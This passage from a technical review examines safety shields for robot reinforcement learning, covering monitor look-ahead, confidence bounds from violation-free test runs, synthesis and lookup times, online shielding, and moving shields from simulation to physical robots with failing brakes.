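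The monitor's look-ahead is weaker than a safety game's. It accepts an action if the automaton still has some path to an accepting state. For example, one constraint requires the robot to close the fridge if it has ever opened it. The monitor lets the robot open the fridge because closing the door afterward would satisfy the constraint, even though someone might put a chair in front of the open door. A safety game that included the chair would let the robot open the fridge only if it could close the door whatever anyone else did, so it might forbid opening the fridge.

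The guarantee also requires a perfect model of the actions' effects and perfect information about which facts are true. A simulator can supply this information, and Yang, Raman and colleagues read the objects' locations and states directly from one for 20 household tasks with five constraints each. They also deployed the system on a physical robot and report that it strictly followed the constraints. On a physical robot, though, the monitor would fail if the robot misclassified an open fridge as closed from its camera images, even if the formula had been carefully checked.

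*Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) applies temporal logic even earlier, before the robot moves. It used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a 3 by 3 metre area. Learned policies carried out basic movements such as turning on the spot, and a planner combined them into a route that satisfied a timed formula. In one mission, the robot stayed within 25 centimetres of a goal from second 20 to second 25, returned to its starting point between seconds 30 and 65, and avoided a rectangular zone on the way back, as required. This shows that learned policies can meet a timed rule on a physical robot, but the planner does not correct unsafe actions proposed by a policy, as a shield would.

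### Learning on the robot itself

Robots that learn on hardware often rely on simpler rules than shields for protection. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm to insert plugs and USB connectors, and a UR5 arm to hang up objects and open a drawer. They considered safety shields too demanding in hardware and coordination, so their method, AutoSERL, uses geometric rules based on a single demonstration.

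At each step, a program compares the position of the robot's hand with a moving section of the demonstrated path. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres away and the nearest point lies ahead, a motion planner moves the hand back to within 5 millimetres of that point. A second rule treats the arm as stuck if the hand has made less than 5 millimetres of progress along the path over 20 steps while near the object. The planner then returns the hand to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Neither rule uses an automaton or a list of safe actions, and neither comes with a proof. The hand's range of movement is also small, extending only 3 centimetres to each side of the starting position for the insertion tasks.

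Training took between 8 and 45 minutes per task. The researchers then switched the corrections off and tested each of the six policies 50 times, and every test succeeded. SERL, the underlying learning method without the corrections, had the same training time and 20 demonstrations instead of one. It succeeded 20 times out of 50 with the USB connector, 6 times with a correction tape and never in the other four tasks.

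When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed the rule for freeing a stuck arm but kept the one that guides it along the path, the arm did worse than with no corrections. The guidance could lead the arm into positions where it was about to get stuck, and nothing then freed it. A correction that looks safe by itself can therefore cause trouble if nobody checks what comes next. In the drawer task, they also left the corrections on throughout training. Performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined, partly because the policy had come to rely on the corrections. AutoSERL normally switches them off once an episode succeeds with fewer than ten corrections, which a classical shield can't do without losing its guarantee.

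The paper reports task success and how the number of corrections fell during training, but it doesn't report the number of collisions, so its results don't measure safety. A policy that scrapes the socket before inserting the plug still counts as successful.

Ji, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Safe Control of Continuum Manipulator Using Shielded Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a continuum manipulator, a robot that bends along its length instead of turning at a few joints and is especially hard to model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Support-Enhanced Granular-Jamming Gripper for RL-based Grasping with Continuum Manipulators*, explain that its shape depends on the load and on its earlier movements, so the same command can lead to different positions. A cautious abstraction would have to include all of these positions.

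Könighofer and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues as their example of shielding in robotics. Ji and colleagues' work can't count as a demonstration of an automaton-based shield, because neither its title nor the citation establishes that the shield comes from an automaton or a safety game. "Shielded" can refer to many kinds of filter, as it did for Thumm and Althoff's arm. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a reaching policy in a randomized simulation and ran it on the physical manipulator. They handled the uncertainty mechanically, with a gripper that stays soft until it has closed around the object and so tolerates position errors that a rigid one wouldn't.

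The table compares the three experiments with the most detailed hardware reports.

| | Narasimhan and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | F1/10 car | Jaco and Baxter arms | Franka and UR5 arms |
| What chose the actions | conventional controller | policy trained in simulation | policy trained on the robot |
| What restricted them | probabilistic shield | barrier functions, with constraints from an automaton | geometric rules, during training only |
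| Source of the state | laser scans | motion capture and a camera | cameras and the arm's own sensors |
| Physical runs | number not given | an example run | 50 test runs per task |
| Interventions or corrections | marked on the recorded drives, no total | no hardware figures | falling during training, none in tests |
| Violations | none with the shield | no hardware figures | not counted |
| Unprotected comparison on hardware | yes, it broke the rule | no | yes, but only for task success |

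None of the three combines an automaton-based shield with learning on the physical robot.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot violates its rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. It then completes n runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

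After 30 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 9.5%, so a robot that breaks its rule in one run out of eleven could still have a clean record. A single violation in those 30 runs would raise the bound to about 15%. After 300 runs without a violation, the bound is about 1%.

The bound is per run, regardless of how long a run lasts. If each of the 30 runs lasts a minute, the robot has driven for only half an hour. Assuming violations occur at a constant rate, that rate could then be as high as six per hour.

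The runs also have to be a fair sample. If they were, the 50 successes per task reported by Liu, Yu and colleagues would give an upper bound of 5.8% on each policy's failure rate, and all 300 together would give about 1% for the average over the six tasks. But the training time reported for each task is the shortest after which AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 runs, so the researchers apparently tested successive versions of each policy until one had a perfect score. This makes the bounds too low. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of passing 50 tests in a row. If ten such policies are tested, the chance that at least one passes is 55%. Testing the chosen policy in 50 new runs would solve this problem.

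The result is also limited because every test used the same starting position. The objects in the main experiments never moved between runs, so the bound doesn't apply to a socket 3 centimetres further to the left.

In evaluating a shield, the number of runs in which it intervened matters more than the total number of runs. If the shield intervened in only 30 of 300 runs without a violation, the other 270 mostly show that the policy behaved well. The upper bound on the risk of a violation when the shield has to intervene is then 9.5%, rather than the 1% obtained by counting all 300 runs. Hardware reports should therefore count interventions, and a reckless controller can be a better test than a well-trained policy.

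A small experiment can show that a shield helps. Suppose a robot breaks its rule in five of ten runs without a shield and in none of ten runs with one. If the shield made no difference, all five violations would fall in the unshielded group only 1.6% of the time. The comparison works because the unshielded robot breaks the rule so often. If it did so in only 2% of its runs, it would have a 55% chance of completing 30 runs without a violation, so 30 shielded runs without one would not show that the shield helped. Narasimhan and colleagues had a suitable baseline for such a comparison and would only have needed to repeat and count the drives.

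### When the proof can carry the claim

One could reply that 30 drives do not have to show that a car is safe, because the theorem already covers every drive. On this view, the drives only have to show that the engineers have connected the sensors, the shield and the motors correctly.

This reply is right about faults that appear whenever the shield has to act. If a programmer has mixed up two actions or rounded distances the wrong way, the robot will soon break its rule. If a fault causes a violation in half of all interventions, a test with ten interventions would miss it only about once in a thousand times. A few runs are enough to find such mistakes, provided the tests force the shield to intervene in the different situations it has to handle.

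The proof assumes, but does not show, that the model covers rare events. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. For the F1/10 car, the model assumes limits on the leader's speed and on the network delay. If the leader brakes harder than expected or the WiFi link fails for a second, the theorem no longer applies, and 30 clean drives are weak evidence that neither will happen.

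An engineer can test these assumptions without waiting for a collision. The car could record at every step whether the new distance and delay were among those the model allows. At ten steps per second, a one-minute drive gives 600 checks, while counting collisions gives only one result. The checks aren't independent, so they give less evidence than 600 separate drives would. But as with the paradise state, a single step the model doesn't allow shows that the abstraction is wrong, even if the car was never in danger.

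For an absolute guarantee, engineers can often make the model safe by adding generous margins. For example, a lead vehicle can't stop faster than its tyres allow, so the model can assume it brakes that hard. With such a margin and a bounded sensor error, the proof can establish safety and the demonstration can be short.

Every probabilistic guarantee also needs data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that shields usually require the safety-relevant dynamics to be known, but that in practice they seldom are. In their experiments, the robust shield, which estimates ranges from data, permitted policies with higher returns as the number of samples grew. As with the test drives, if a robot has moved 300 times without slipping, the probability of a slip could still be about 1% per move. To justify a shield that assumes 0.1%, the corridor robot would need to make about 3,000 moves without a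 slip.

The reply also fails when the proof doesn't cover the physical danger. For the hot-dog arms, the proof covers only the hand's path, so it can't show that the elbow will never hit anyone. AutoSERL has no safety proof, so evidence of its safety can only come from its runs.

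## Computing time and control rates

A shield is useful only if it responds before the robot acts. Engineers compute the shield before the robot starts, a step called synthesis. The finished shield then takes up memory on the robot, and consulting it takes time at every decision. Some shields avoid most of the synthesis and storage by doing more computation while the robot moves.

### Linear time on a graph that grows exponentially

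A program can compute the winning region by working backwards from the crashes in rounds. To avoid rechecking every state in every round, it gives each state a counter that starts at the number of available actions. In the dry corridor, the counter at (2, 1) starts at three. When the program finds that (0, 2) is a trap, it goes back along the transitions that lead there, crosses out "accelerate" at (2, 1) and lowers the counter to two. If a counter reaches zero, that state is unsafe too, and the program continues backwards from there. It handles each transition at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game graph.

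The graph grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Six variables with 20 values each give 20⁶ = 64 million states. If the safety automaton has 10 states and the robot has 5 actions with 4 possible outcomes each, the game has 640 million states and 12.8 billion transitions. The table shows how long a program would take at 10 million transitions per second.

| Model | Time to solve the game |
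|---|---|
| Six variables, 20 values each | 21 minutes |
| Seven variables, 20 values each | 7 hours |
| Six variables, 40 values each | 23 hours |
| Eight variables, 20 values each | 6 days |

A computer ten times faster wouldn't make up for even one more variable, so it is usually better to simplify the model first. Suppose the six variables are the x and y positions and the speeds of two robots that only have to avoid each other in open space. Their safety depends on their relative position, so the differences in x and y can replace the four coordinates. Each difference has 39 possible values, from −19 to 19, which reduces the number of states from 64 million to about 608,000. Kochdumper and colleagues use the same idea in their reachability-based filter. A car moves in the same way wherever it is and whichever way it points, so they only have to divide up the remaining variables, such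 as speed.

Changing coordinates can also reduce the number of cells. If a robot must stay out of a circular zone, the edge of the zone cuts through many square cells, and a cautious abstraction treats all of them as unsafe. If the coordinates are instead distance and angle from the centre, the edge lies at a single distance, so much larger cells describe it just as well. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that such transformations greatly reduced the number of cells in every case tested. The reductions are approximate because the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields they compared looked alike.

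### Measured synthesis times

Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields on a computer with an Intel i7-4790K processor and 16 GB of memory. The shield for their 15-by-9 grid took 0.6 seconds. The one for the smaller 9-by-9 grid took 2 seconds, and its automaton also had to count the robot's steps on bombs. The shield for the car driving around a block took 2 seconds, and the one for the water tank took less than 1 second.

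Shields for larger models can take hours to compute. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) cites a probabilistic shield by Jansen and others that took about six hours on a standard notebook, although it considered only the next ten steps. The task had four adversaries, but the program analysed just one and combined the results for all four while the agent ran. The table compares this shield with some from earlier sections.

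| Shield | Size of the model | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues | 602 game states | under 1 second |
| Surveillance drone, Humphrey and colleagues | 115 automaton states | 690 seconds |
| Two cars at an intersection, Cano Córdoba and colleagues | 1.1 million combinations | 1.5 seconds, or 167 with a three-step delay |
| Three cars in a line, Brorholt and colleagues | gaps of up to 50 metres | 78 minutes for the central shield |
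| Several moving agents, Jansen and others | ten steps, one adversary | about 6 hours |

The times were measured on different computers, but hardware alone can't explain such large differences. The number of states is also a poor predictor of computing time. The drone's shield took far longer to compute than the undelayed shield for the two cars, even though the drone's automaton is tiny, because the program has to track sets of states. Jansen's shield required computing probabilities, which takes more work than listing safe and unsafe states.

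Humphrey and colleagues first build the combined automaton state by state, then do most of their computation with binary decision diagrams, which describe a whole set of states through shared yes-or-no questions. These diagrams can be much smaller than a list of the states when the set has a regular structure, but they can also grow very large.

Shield synthesis runs only once if the model stays the same, but must be repeated if the model changes during learning. The method in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns the shield's model during training, which increased the total time for training and testing by up to 153.7 minutes.

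### Storing the shield

The simplest stored shield is a table with one bit for each action in each game state. For the six-variable example, the table takes 3.2 billion bits, or 400 megabytes. A probabilistic shield that stores each risk as a four-byte number, so that an operator can change the threshold later, needs 12.8 gigabytes, which is more memory than many small onboard computers have.

Most of these entries repeat their neighbours. For a dry corridor of 100 cells, a table has about 300 entries, but two comparisons, of the free distance with one cell and with three, are enough to find the permitted speeds. A decision tree stores a shield as a series of such comparisons. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* recommends trees over tables for embedded devices, the small computers inside machines. When its shields were converted to trees, the trees had between a hundredth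 and a tenth as many nodes as the tables had cells. The saving in memory is smaller, because a node stores a variable, a threshold and links to other nodes, while a table cell may need only a few bits.

A shield can also store entries only for situations that come up. Heck and colleagues found that the extra memory for their shields didn't depend directly on the size of the model. In the worst case, it grows linearly with the number of different state-action pairs the shield checks, which can't exceed the number of times the agent consults it.

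### Looking up an action

Reading an entry from a table in working memory usually takes well under a microsecond, and the time barely depends on the table's size. A single read from a flash drive may take around a tenth of a millisecond. Könighofer and colleagues argue against shields computed in advance partly on the grounds that lookups in a huge database are slow, but their experiments don't measure these lookups. Even with a flash drive, the lookup should rarely be the main problem for a robot that makes ten decisions per second.

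Heck and colleagues measured how many times per second an agent could query their shields. The version with the largest overhead, which keeps updating itself while the agent acts, handled more than 900 queries per second on their largest model and more than 700 with the largest shield, or at most about 1.1 and 1.4 milliseconds per query. These times include simulating the environment and the initial setup, so the shield alone was faster.

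### Computing the shield on the way to the next decision

Online shielding avoids the exhaustive computation by analysing only the states that the robot could reach soon. It suits robots that make a decision only now and then, such as a service robot that picks a new corridor at each crossing. While the robot drives down one corridor, the program has time to prepare for the next choice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method in detail:

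1. When the robot enters a corridor, the program works out where the other agents could be by the time the robot reaches the next crossing, and how likely each possibility is.
2. From each of these situations, it follows all the agents for another h steps.
3. For each corridor that the robot could choose at the crossing, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation during those steps.
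4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors with too high a risk.

The model counts steps, so no path can return to an earlier state, and the program can compute the probabilities efficiently. If another agent picks a new route, the program can repeat the analysis from the observed situation and reuse most of its earlier results.

The usual threshold depends on the lowest risk among the available actions. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than that lowest risk. With δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 0.02, it permits risks of up to 0.04. The safest action always passes, so the robot always has at least one permitted action. But if one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk.

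The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of the video game Snake, where each snake has to avoid the other's body and its own. They used a laptop processor, an Intel i7-4700MQ at 2.4 GHz, with 16 GB of memory. The table shows the mean and the longest of 200 measured times for different horizons.

| Steps after the next crossing | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
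| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| nearly 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

Computing time grows exponentially with the horizon, but the horizon can't be very short. Könighofer and colleagues recommend one longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions, because otherwise the robot may enter a corridor and find only dangerous choices at the far end. In their learning experiments with a simple Q-learner, a horizon of 15 was enough to prevent every loss by collision.

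Every game had two snakes, so these measurements don't show how computing time grows with the number of agents. The theoretical bound on the number of states is proportional to l raised to the power of the number of crossings each snake can reach, summed over all snakes, where l is the snakes' length. If each snake can reach three crossings, adding a third snake of length 10 could multiply the number of states by 1,000. But the bound also grows about elevenfold when two snakes lengthen from 10 to 15, yet the measured times hardly changed. The bound is therefore too loose to predict how long a game with three snakes would take.

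Comparing these times with the six hours for Jansen's shield is also difficult, because the online program has to run again for every decision. At one second per decision, it reaches six hours after 21,600 decisions. A physical robot can avoid waiting for the program by running it while driving. A fast simulator has no travel time to use this way, so 100,000 decisions would take a learner about 28 hours.

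Online shielding also works badly if every state requires a decision. The corridor robot from earlier sections chooses a speed at every step, so the program would have almost no time between decisions, and the number of possible futures would grow very quickly.

### Solvers with a time limit

The continuous-space shield of Kim and colleagues also computes while the robot runs. It checks proposed actions quickly, but it needs an optimizer to correct unsafe ones and has a simpler solver as a backup.

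The algorithm starts the solver only after the optimizer has failed, so their running times add up. If the shield has 100 milliseconds and the optimizer may use 80, the solver has only 20 left. The algorithm sets no time limit for the solver and has no further fallback. A designer could start both programs at once on separate processor cores, so that the solver's answer is ready when the optimizer's time runs out.

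Average times are especially misleading for this kind of shield. Suppose a check takes 0.1 milliseconds, a correction takes another 50 milliseconds, and the shield corrects 8% of actions. The average is then about 4 milliseconds, but each correction takes more than ten times as long. The slow steps are also the dangerous ones, because they occur when the policy has proposed an unsafe action.

Kim and colleagues don't report the time limit or the time per step, and they list computing time as an open problem. In their comparison of methods, they classify both their own shield and the original shield of Alshiekh and colleagues as unsuitable for real-time use. The second classification is harder to justify, because a robot can look up the original shield's permitted actions without a solver.

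The reachability-based filter of Kochdumper and colleagues solves a similar optimization problem. They speed it up by replacing curved constraints with straight ones, which makes the problem much easier but excludes some safe commands. They also compute reachable sets in advance. Their car model with five state variables needed 5 of these sets, and their planar quadrotor model with six needed 256, because the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of variables the program has to divide up. They tested the filter on a physical F1/10 car to show that it is fast enough for a real system.

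### How much time a robot has

A robot that makes 10 decisions per second has 100 milliseconds for each. At a control rate of 500 updates per second, it has 2 milliseconds for each. The shield gets only part of this time. If a camera system takes 60 of the 100 milliseconds and the policy takes 15, the shield has at most 25.

At 10 decisions per second, a stored shield runs easily within the time available. Even the updating shield of Heck and colleagues would take only 1 or 2 milliseconds on average on a similar computer. At 500 updates per second, the updating shield would leave almost no time for other computation, though a plain table lookup would still fit. This is another reason to put the shield above the motor controller.

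Online shielding needs much more time between decisions. A robot that drives at 1 metre per second between crossings 5 metres apart has 5 seconds for each decision, which is longer than any of the measured times for a horizon of 20 steps. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that even a horizon of nearly 30 steps could be practical in a factory where each task takes minutes.

A robot can make decisions at a high rate and still act on old information. If it processes several camera images at once, each at a different stage, it can send 20 commands per second even though each command uses an image that is 150 milliseconds, or three steps, old. A car driving at 10 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, and if another car approaches at the same speed, the gap shrinks by 3 metres.

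The shield's own computing time is part of this delay. If sensing takes 120 milliseconds and the shield takes 30, the shield has to account for 150. A safety game with delayed observations can model this delay, but the designer has to round it up to whole steps. At 20 decisions per second, 155 milliseconds counts as four steps. A slow lookup can therefore add a step of delay, which can make the synthesis slower too.

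### Average and worst-case times

Suppose a shield usually needs 1 millisecond, but one query in a thousand takes 50 milliseconds. It handles about 950 queries per second on average, but in a 500 Hz control loop it misses its deadline about every two seconds. Each time, the robot goes without a new answer for 25 updates.

Heck and colleagues report averages, which can't rule out such delays. Könighofer and colleagues also report the longest measured time, which is more useful, but they point out that their method doesn't guarantee a maximum computing time. If their 200 measurements were independent, up to 1.5% of all computations could take longer than the longest one measured, at the 95% confidence level. For a robot that makes a decision every 10 seconds, that would be up to about five computations per hour.

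The maximum computing time is easier to guarantee for a stored shield, because a table needs one read and a decision tree needs at most as many comparisons as there are on its longest branch. Humphrey and colleagues produce their shields in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, so such a shield could be built as a separate circuit, where no other program can delay it.

Few measurements come from onboard computers. Alshiekh and colleagues measured synthesis times and Könighofer and colleagues measured online times on ordinary PC processors, and a small onboard computer could be several times slower. The slower speed matters little for synthesis, which can run elsewhere, but it reduces how far ahead an online shield can look. The shield on the networked F1/10 car ran on the car itself, so a small stored shield can work on such hardware.

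### What the robot does when the answer is late

The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does after a missed deadline. A common solution is a watchdog, a timer that triggers a fallback action if no answer has arrived in time. Suppose the corridor robot is at (1, 2) on the dry floor. If its motor controller repeats the last command, the robot holds speed 2 and hits the wall. If it brakes, the robot moves one cell, touches the wall at speed 1 and can still stop. Braking is safe from every state in that winning region, so it is a valid fallback however many answers arrive late.

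Könighofer and colleagues recommend online shielding only where the agent can do something else, such as wait, until the analysis is complete. A robot waiting at a crossing may still be in the path of another vehicle, so the designer has to check that waiting there is safe.

If a new plan is late, the filter of Kochdumper and colleagues could keep using the previous one. The flat quadrotor, for example, could follow the rest of its half-second plan for up to another 0.48 seconds, provided the obstacles move as predicted.

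Letting the policy act without the shield is the riskiest option, especially if the policy was trained with one. Könighofer and colleagues trained several deep Q-networks to play Snake aggressively by cutting off the opponent, then tested each in 1,000 games with and without a shield.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
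| Shield with a penalty for each blocked action, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a penalty for each blocked action, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four networks played about equally well. With it off, the networks trained with a shield won far fewer games than the one trained without it, and penalties for blocked actions only partly closed the gap. The shield was off for the whole game in these tests, so an occasional late response from it would do less damage.

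## Moving a shield from simulation to a physical robot

A shield that runs fast enough can still permit the wrong action if the robot behaves differently from the simulator its model describes. Engineers often develop a policy and its shield in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and then install both on the robot. They carry over the policy, the specification, the abstraction and the labelling, the function that turns sensor readings into states of the abstraction. Any one of these can fail while the others still work.

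### What survives the move

The specification is the safest of the four to carry over. The rule G(no crash) doesn't mention brakes, floors or sensors, so it means the same on the robot as in the simulator. A rule about timing, such as "stopped one step later", can carry over unchanged only if a step lasts as long on the robot as in the simulator. If the simulated robot decides twice a second and the real one four times, this rule allows half a second in simulation but only a quarter of a second on the robot.

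A policy trained in simulation often performs badly on a physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. If the abstraction and the labelling are correct, a shield's safety proof holds for every policy, so poor transfer reduces the robot's reward without making it unsafe.

The abstraction describes what the machine can do, and that description may be false. Aljalbout and colleagues define a dynamics gap, which measures how far the simulator's transitions T_sim differ from the real ones T_real:

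G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ],

where D is a measure of difference and the average E runs over the states and actions that occur in reality. This average is a poor guide to whether a shield will transfer. A simulated floor on which the robot slips at every other move differs a lot from a dry one, yet a worst-case shield computed for it is safe on the dry floor, because not slipping is one of the outcomes it covers. A brake that fails once in 10,000 uses hardly changes the average, but it can make the abstraction false.

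The shield's model can be generated automatically from Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, but not from a physical robot. A designer can generate the model from a simulator instead, but the shield then won't account for anything the simulator leaves out.

The labelling can fail even when the abstraction is correct. Rounding distances down to whole cells is cautious enough when a simulator supplies exact positions, but not when a physical robot's range sensor can be off by up to 0.2 metres. The sensor may measure 1.6 metres (3.2 cells) when the true distance is 1.4 metres (2.8 cells). The labelling then gives 3 cells instead of 2, the dry-floor shield permits speed 2, and the robot hits the wall. To prevent this, the labelling has to subtract the largest sensor error before it rounds.

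### A brake that sometimes fails

Suppose the simulated corridor robot's brakes always work, but on the physical robot a brake command can fail and leave the speed unchanged for that step. Brake commands never fail twice in a row.

On the dry floor, a robot at speed 1 needs no free cells if the stop command works, because it can stop where it is. If the command fails, the robot moves one cell before the next command, which must work, so it needs one free cell.

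At speed 2 the robot used to need one cell. Now the worst case alternates between failure and success:

| Brake command | Speed afterwards | Cells moved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| works | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| fails | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| works | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The second failure is possible because a successful brake came in between. To check that no other sequence is worse, let n(v) be the cells needed at speed v if the next brake may fail, and m(v) the cells needed if the last one failed, so that the next must work:

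m(1) = 0

n(1) = 1 + m(1) = 1

m(2) = 1 + n(1) = 2

n(2) = max(2 + m(2), 1 + n(1)) = 4

The simulator's shield lets the robot accelerate at (3, 1), because three free cells were enough for a move at speed 2 in simulation. The robot arrives at (1, 2), and if the brake then fails, the robot hits the wall. Accelerating at (5, 1) is also unsafe. The robot reaches (3, 2), a failed brake takes it to (1, 2), a successful brake then takes it to (0, 1), and another failure takes it into the wall. A safe move at speed 2 needs six free cells, two to cross and four left afterwards. Even the worst-case shield for the slippery floor required only five, so it would have allowed the crash from (5, 1).

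Training makes the error more dangerous. The robot gets more reward for arriving sooner, so the policy learns to accelerate wherever the simulator's shield allows it. The physical robot will then take the wrongly permitted action on almost every approach to a wall. If the shield tracks its state only through the automaton, the first failed brake puts it in a state the model doesn't cover, and the shield no longer blocks any actions.

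The assumption that failures never occur twice in a row also needs checking. If a brake could fail any number of times in a row, the winning region would contain only states in which the robot is standing still, and the shield would never let it move. But some real faults persist. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators rarely model batteries, although a drop in voltage immediately lowers the torque a motor can deliver. A robot that fails to brake because its battery is weak will probably fail again half a second later.

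### Margins and worst-case disturbances

The quickest remedy is to keep the simulator's shield and subtract a fixed margin from every distance before looking up the permitted actions. In the corridor, the margin has to be three cells. The program must also brake whenever the reduced distance falls outside the table, which can happen after a failed brake.

A designer can instead add the failure to the safety game as a move of the environment. The abstraction then needs one extra bit to record whether the last brake command failed, which at most doubles the number of states. The solver works out the distances itself:

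| Free cells needed to accelerate to or hold | Simulator's shield | With a three-cell margin | With brake failures in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| speed 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Both remedies are safe, but the fixed margin is larger than it needs to be at low speed. It keeps the robot at least three cells, or 1.5 metres, from the wall unless a brake fails. If someone at the end of the corridor has to reach the parcel, the robot may never complete a delivery. The game lets the robot drive as close as one cell from the wall.

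Neither remedy helps with a fault that the designer hasn't thought of, and the worst case can become so bad that no useful shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues discuss this problem for sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes catastrophically. They recommend giving failures a probability, because leaving them out of the model is too optimistic and assuming constant failure is too pessimistic to be useful. They also note that a designer may not have enough data to estimate that probability, which is often the case with a new robot.

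### Shields for probabilities known only as ranges

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court et al.) uses a robust MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The shield must keep the risk below a limit p whichever values an adversary picks from these ranges.

They first take N samples of every action in every state and count how often each next state follows. From these counts they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a range that contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ. For an outcome that never occurred, the upper end of the range is

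1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

The second step computes β(s), an upper bound on the risk from state s if the robot behaves as safely as possible and the probabilities are as bad as the ranges allow. It is 1 after a violation, and elsewhere it comes from repeating

β(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) β(s′),

where P runs over all distributions within the ranges for action a. To find the worst one, a program can start each outcome at its lower limit and assign the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first.

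The learner then assigns each next state a violation budget α(s′) of at least β(s′), as in the group's earlier method for known probabilities. The difference is that the average must stay within the current budget q even under the worst distribution in the ranges:

max_P Σ P(s′) α(s′) ≤ q.

If the learner randomizes between actions, this condition applies to the average over its choices.

Suppose the corridor robot's braking attempts fail independently, and 10 of 1,000 failed in testing. The estimated failure probability is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the robot accelerates at (3, 1), it arrives at (1, 2) and must then brake successfully twice in a row. The estimated risk is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.020, but at the upper end of the interval it is about 0.036. If the limit is 0.03, a shield based on the estimate permits the acceleration, but the robust shield blocks it.

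The safety theorem states that if the true probabilities lie within all the ranges, every policy that obeys the shield respects the limit on the real system. With ψ transitions, the probability that all the ranges are correct is at least 1 − ψτ. Another theorem bounds the lost reward, and this bound shrinks as the ranges narrow. That theorem requires each history of abstract states and actions to correspond to only one history of the full system. Half-metre cells don't meet this condition, because the robot could be anywhere within each cell. The safety theorem doesn't need this condition, but it does need well-defined probabilities for moving between abstract states. Half-metre cells may not provide them, because the chance of entering the next cell may depend on where the robot is in the current one.

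Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs, and Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. They compared the robust shield with one that used the true probabilities and one that treated the estimates as exact. With small and moderate samples, the shield that treated the estimates as exact often broke the limit, though it frequently earned a high reward. The robust shield stayed within the limit, and with enough samples it earned nearly as much reward as the shield with the true probabilities. With too few samples in the slippery version of Pacman, the probability ranges were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

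Each safety figure comes from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even zero violations would only show that the violation rate is below about 6.4%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the tests.

Samples alone also can't prove that an outcome is impossible. If the designer doesn't know which transitions exist, the method must assume a minimum probability for every real transition. If that minimum is 1%, about 370 successful brakes in a row are enough to rule out failure with 95% confidence. But if the brake fails once in 10,000 uses, the assumption is wrong, and the robot would probably still pass the test.

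Collecting samples on a physical robot is slow. A corridor of 100 cells has about 700 combinations of state and action. If each has two outcomes, the permitted 5% error must be split across 1,400 ranges, one for each outcome's probability, and ruling out failure then takes about 1,100 samples per combination. At two moves a second, the robot would have to drive for four and a half days. If its brakes work the same way everywhere, the designer can pool the tests and run them far from any wall, but this adds another assumption about the hardware.

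Most important for transfer, the samples in these experiments came from the same environment the shield ran in. The ranges therefore account for too little data, but not for differences between a simulator and the physical robot. A designer who takes 20,000 samples from a simulator whose brakes never fail gets an upper limit below 0.02% on the failure rate, no matter how often the physical brakes fail, and more samples lower that limit further.

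### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

A shield can also be learned. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to cross furnished rooms using a camera, and tested it in real rooms. Their shield is a neural network rather than an automaton. The network approximates the result of a Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

In the "Sim" stage they trained two policies together, one for reaching the target and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles. For the physical robot's task, this stage used 500 simulated rooms with random furniture and camera angles. The shield comes from the backup policy's value function:

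Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max{ g(s), min Q(o′, a′) }.

Here o is the camera observation, and g(s) is minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it rises towards zero as the robot approaches that obstacle. The minimum runs over the next actions a′. As γ approaches 1 during training, Q approaches the highest value that g will reach if the robot takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible. If the robot would at best pass 0.3 metres from a table, Q is −0.3. The backup policy takes over when Q exceeds a threshold, such as −0.1.

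The value function serves the same purpose as a winning region, since it predicts dangers that have become unavoidable. But it is learned from training data, and nobody has proved it correct. Its advantages are that it needs no grid or hand-written model and that it learns from near misses as well as collisions.

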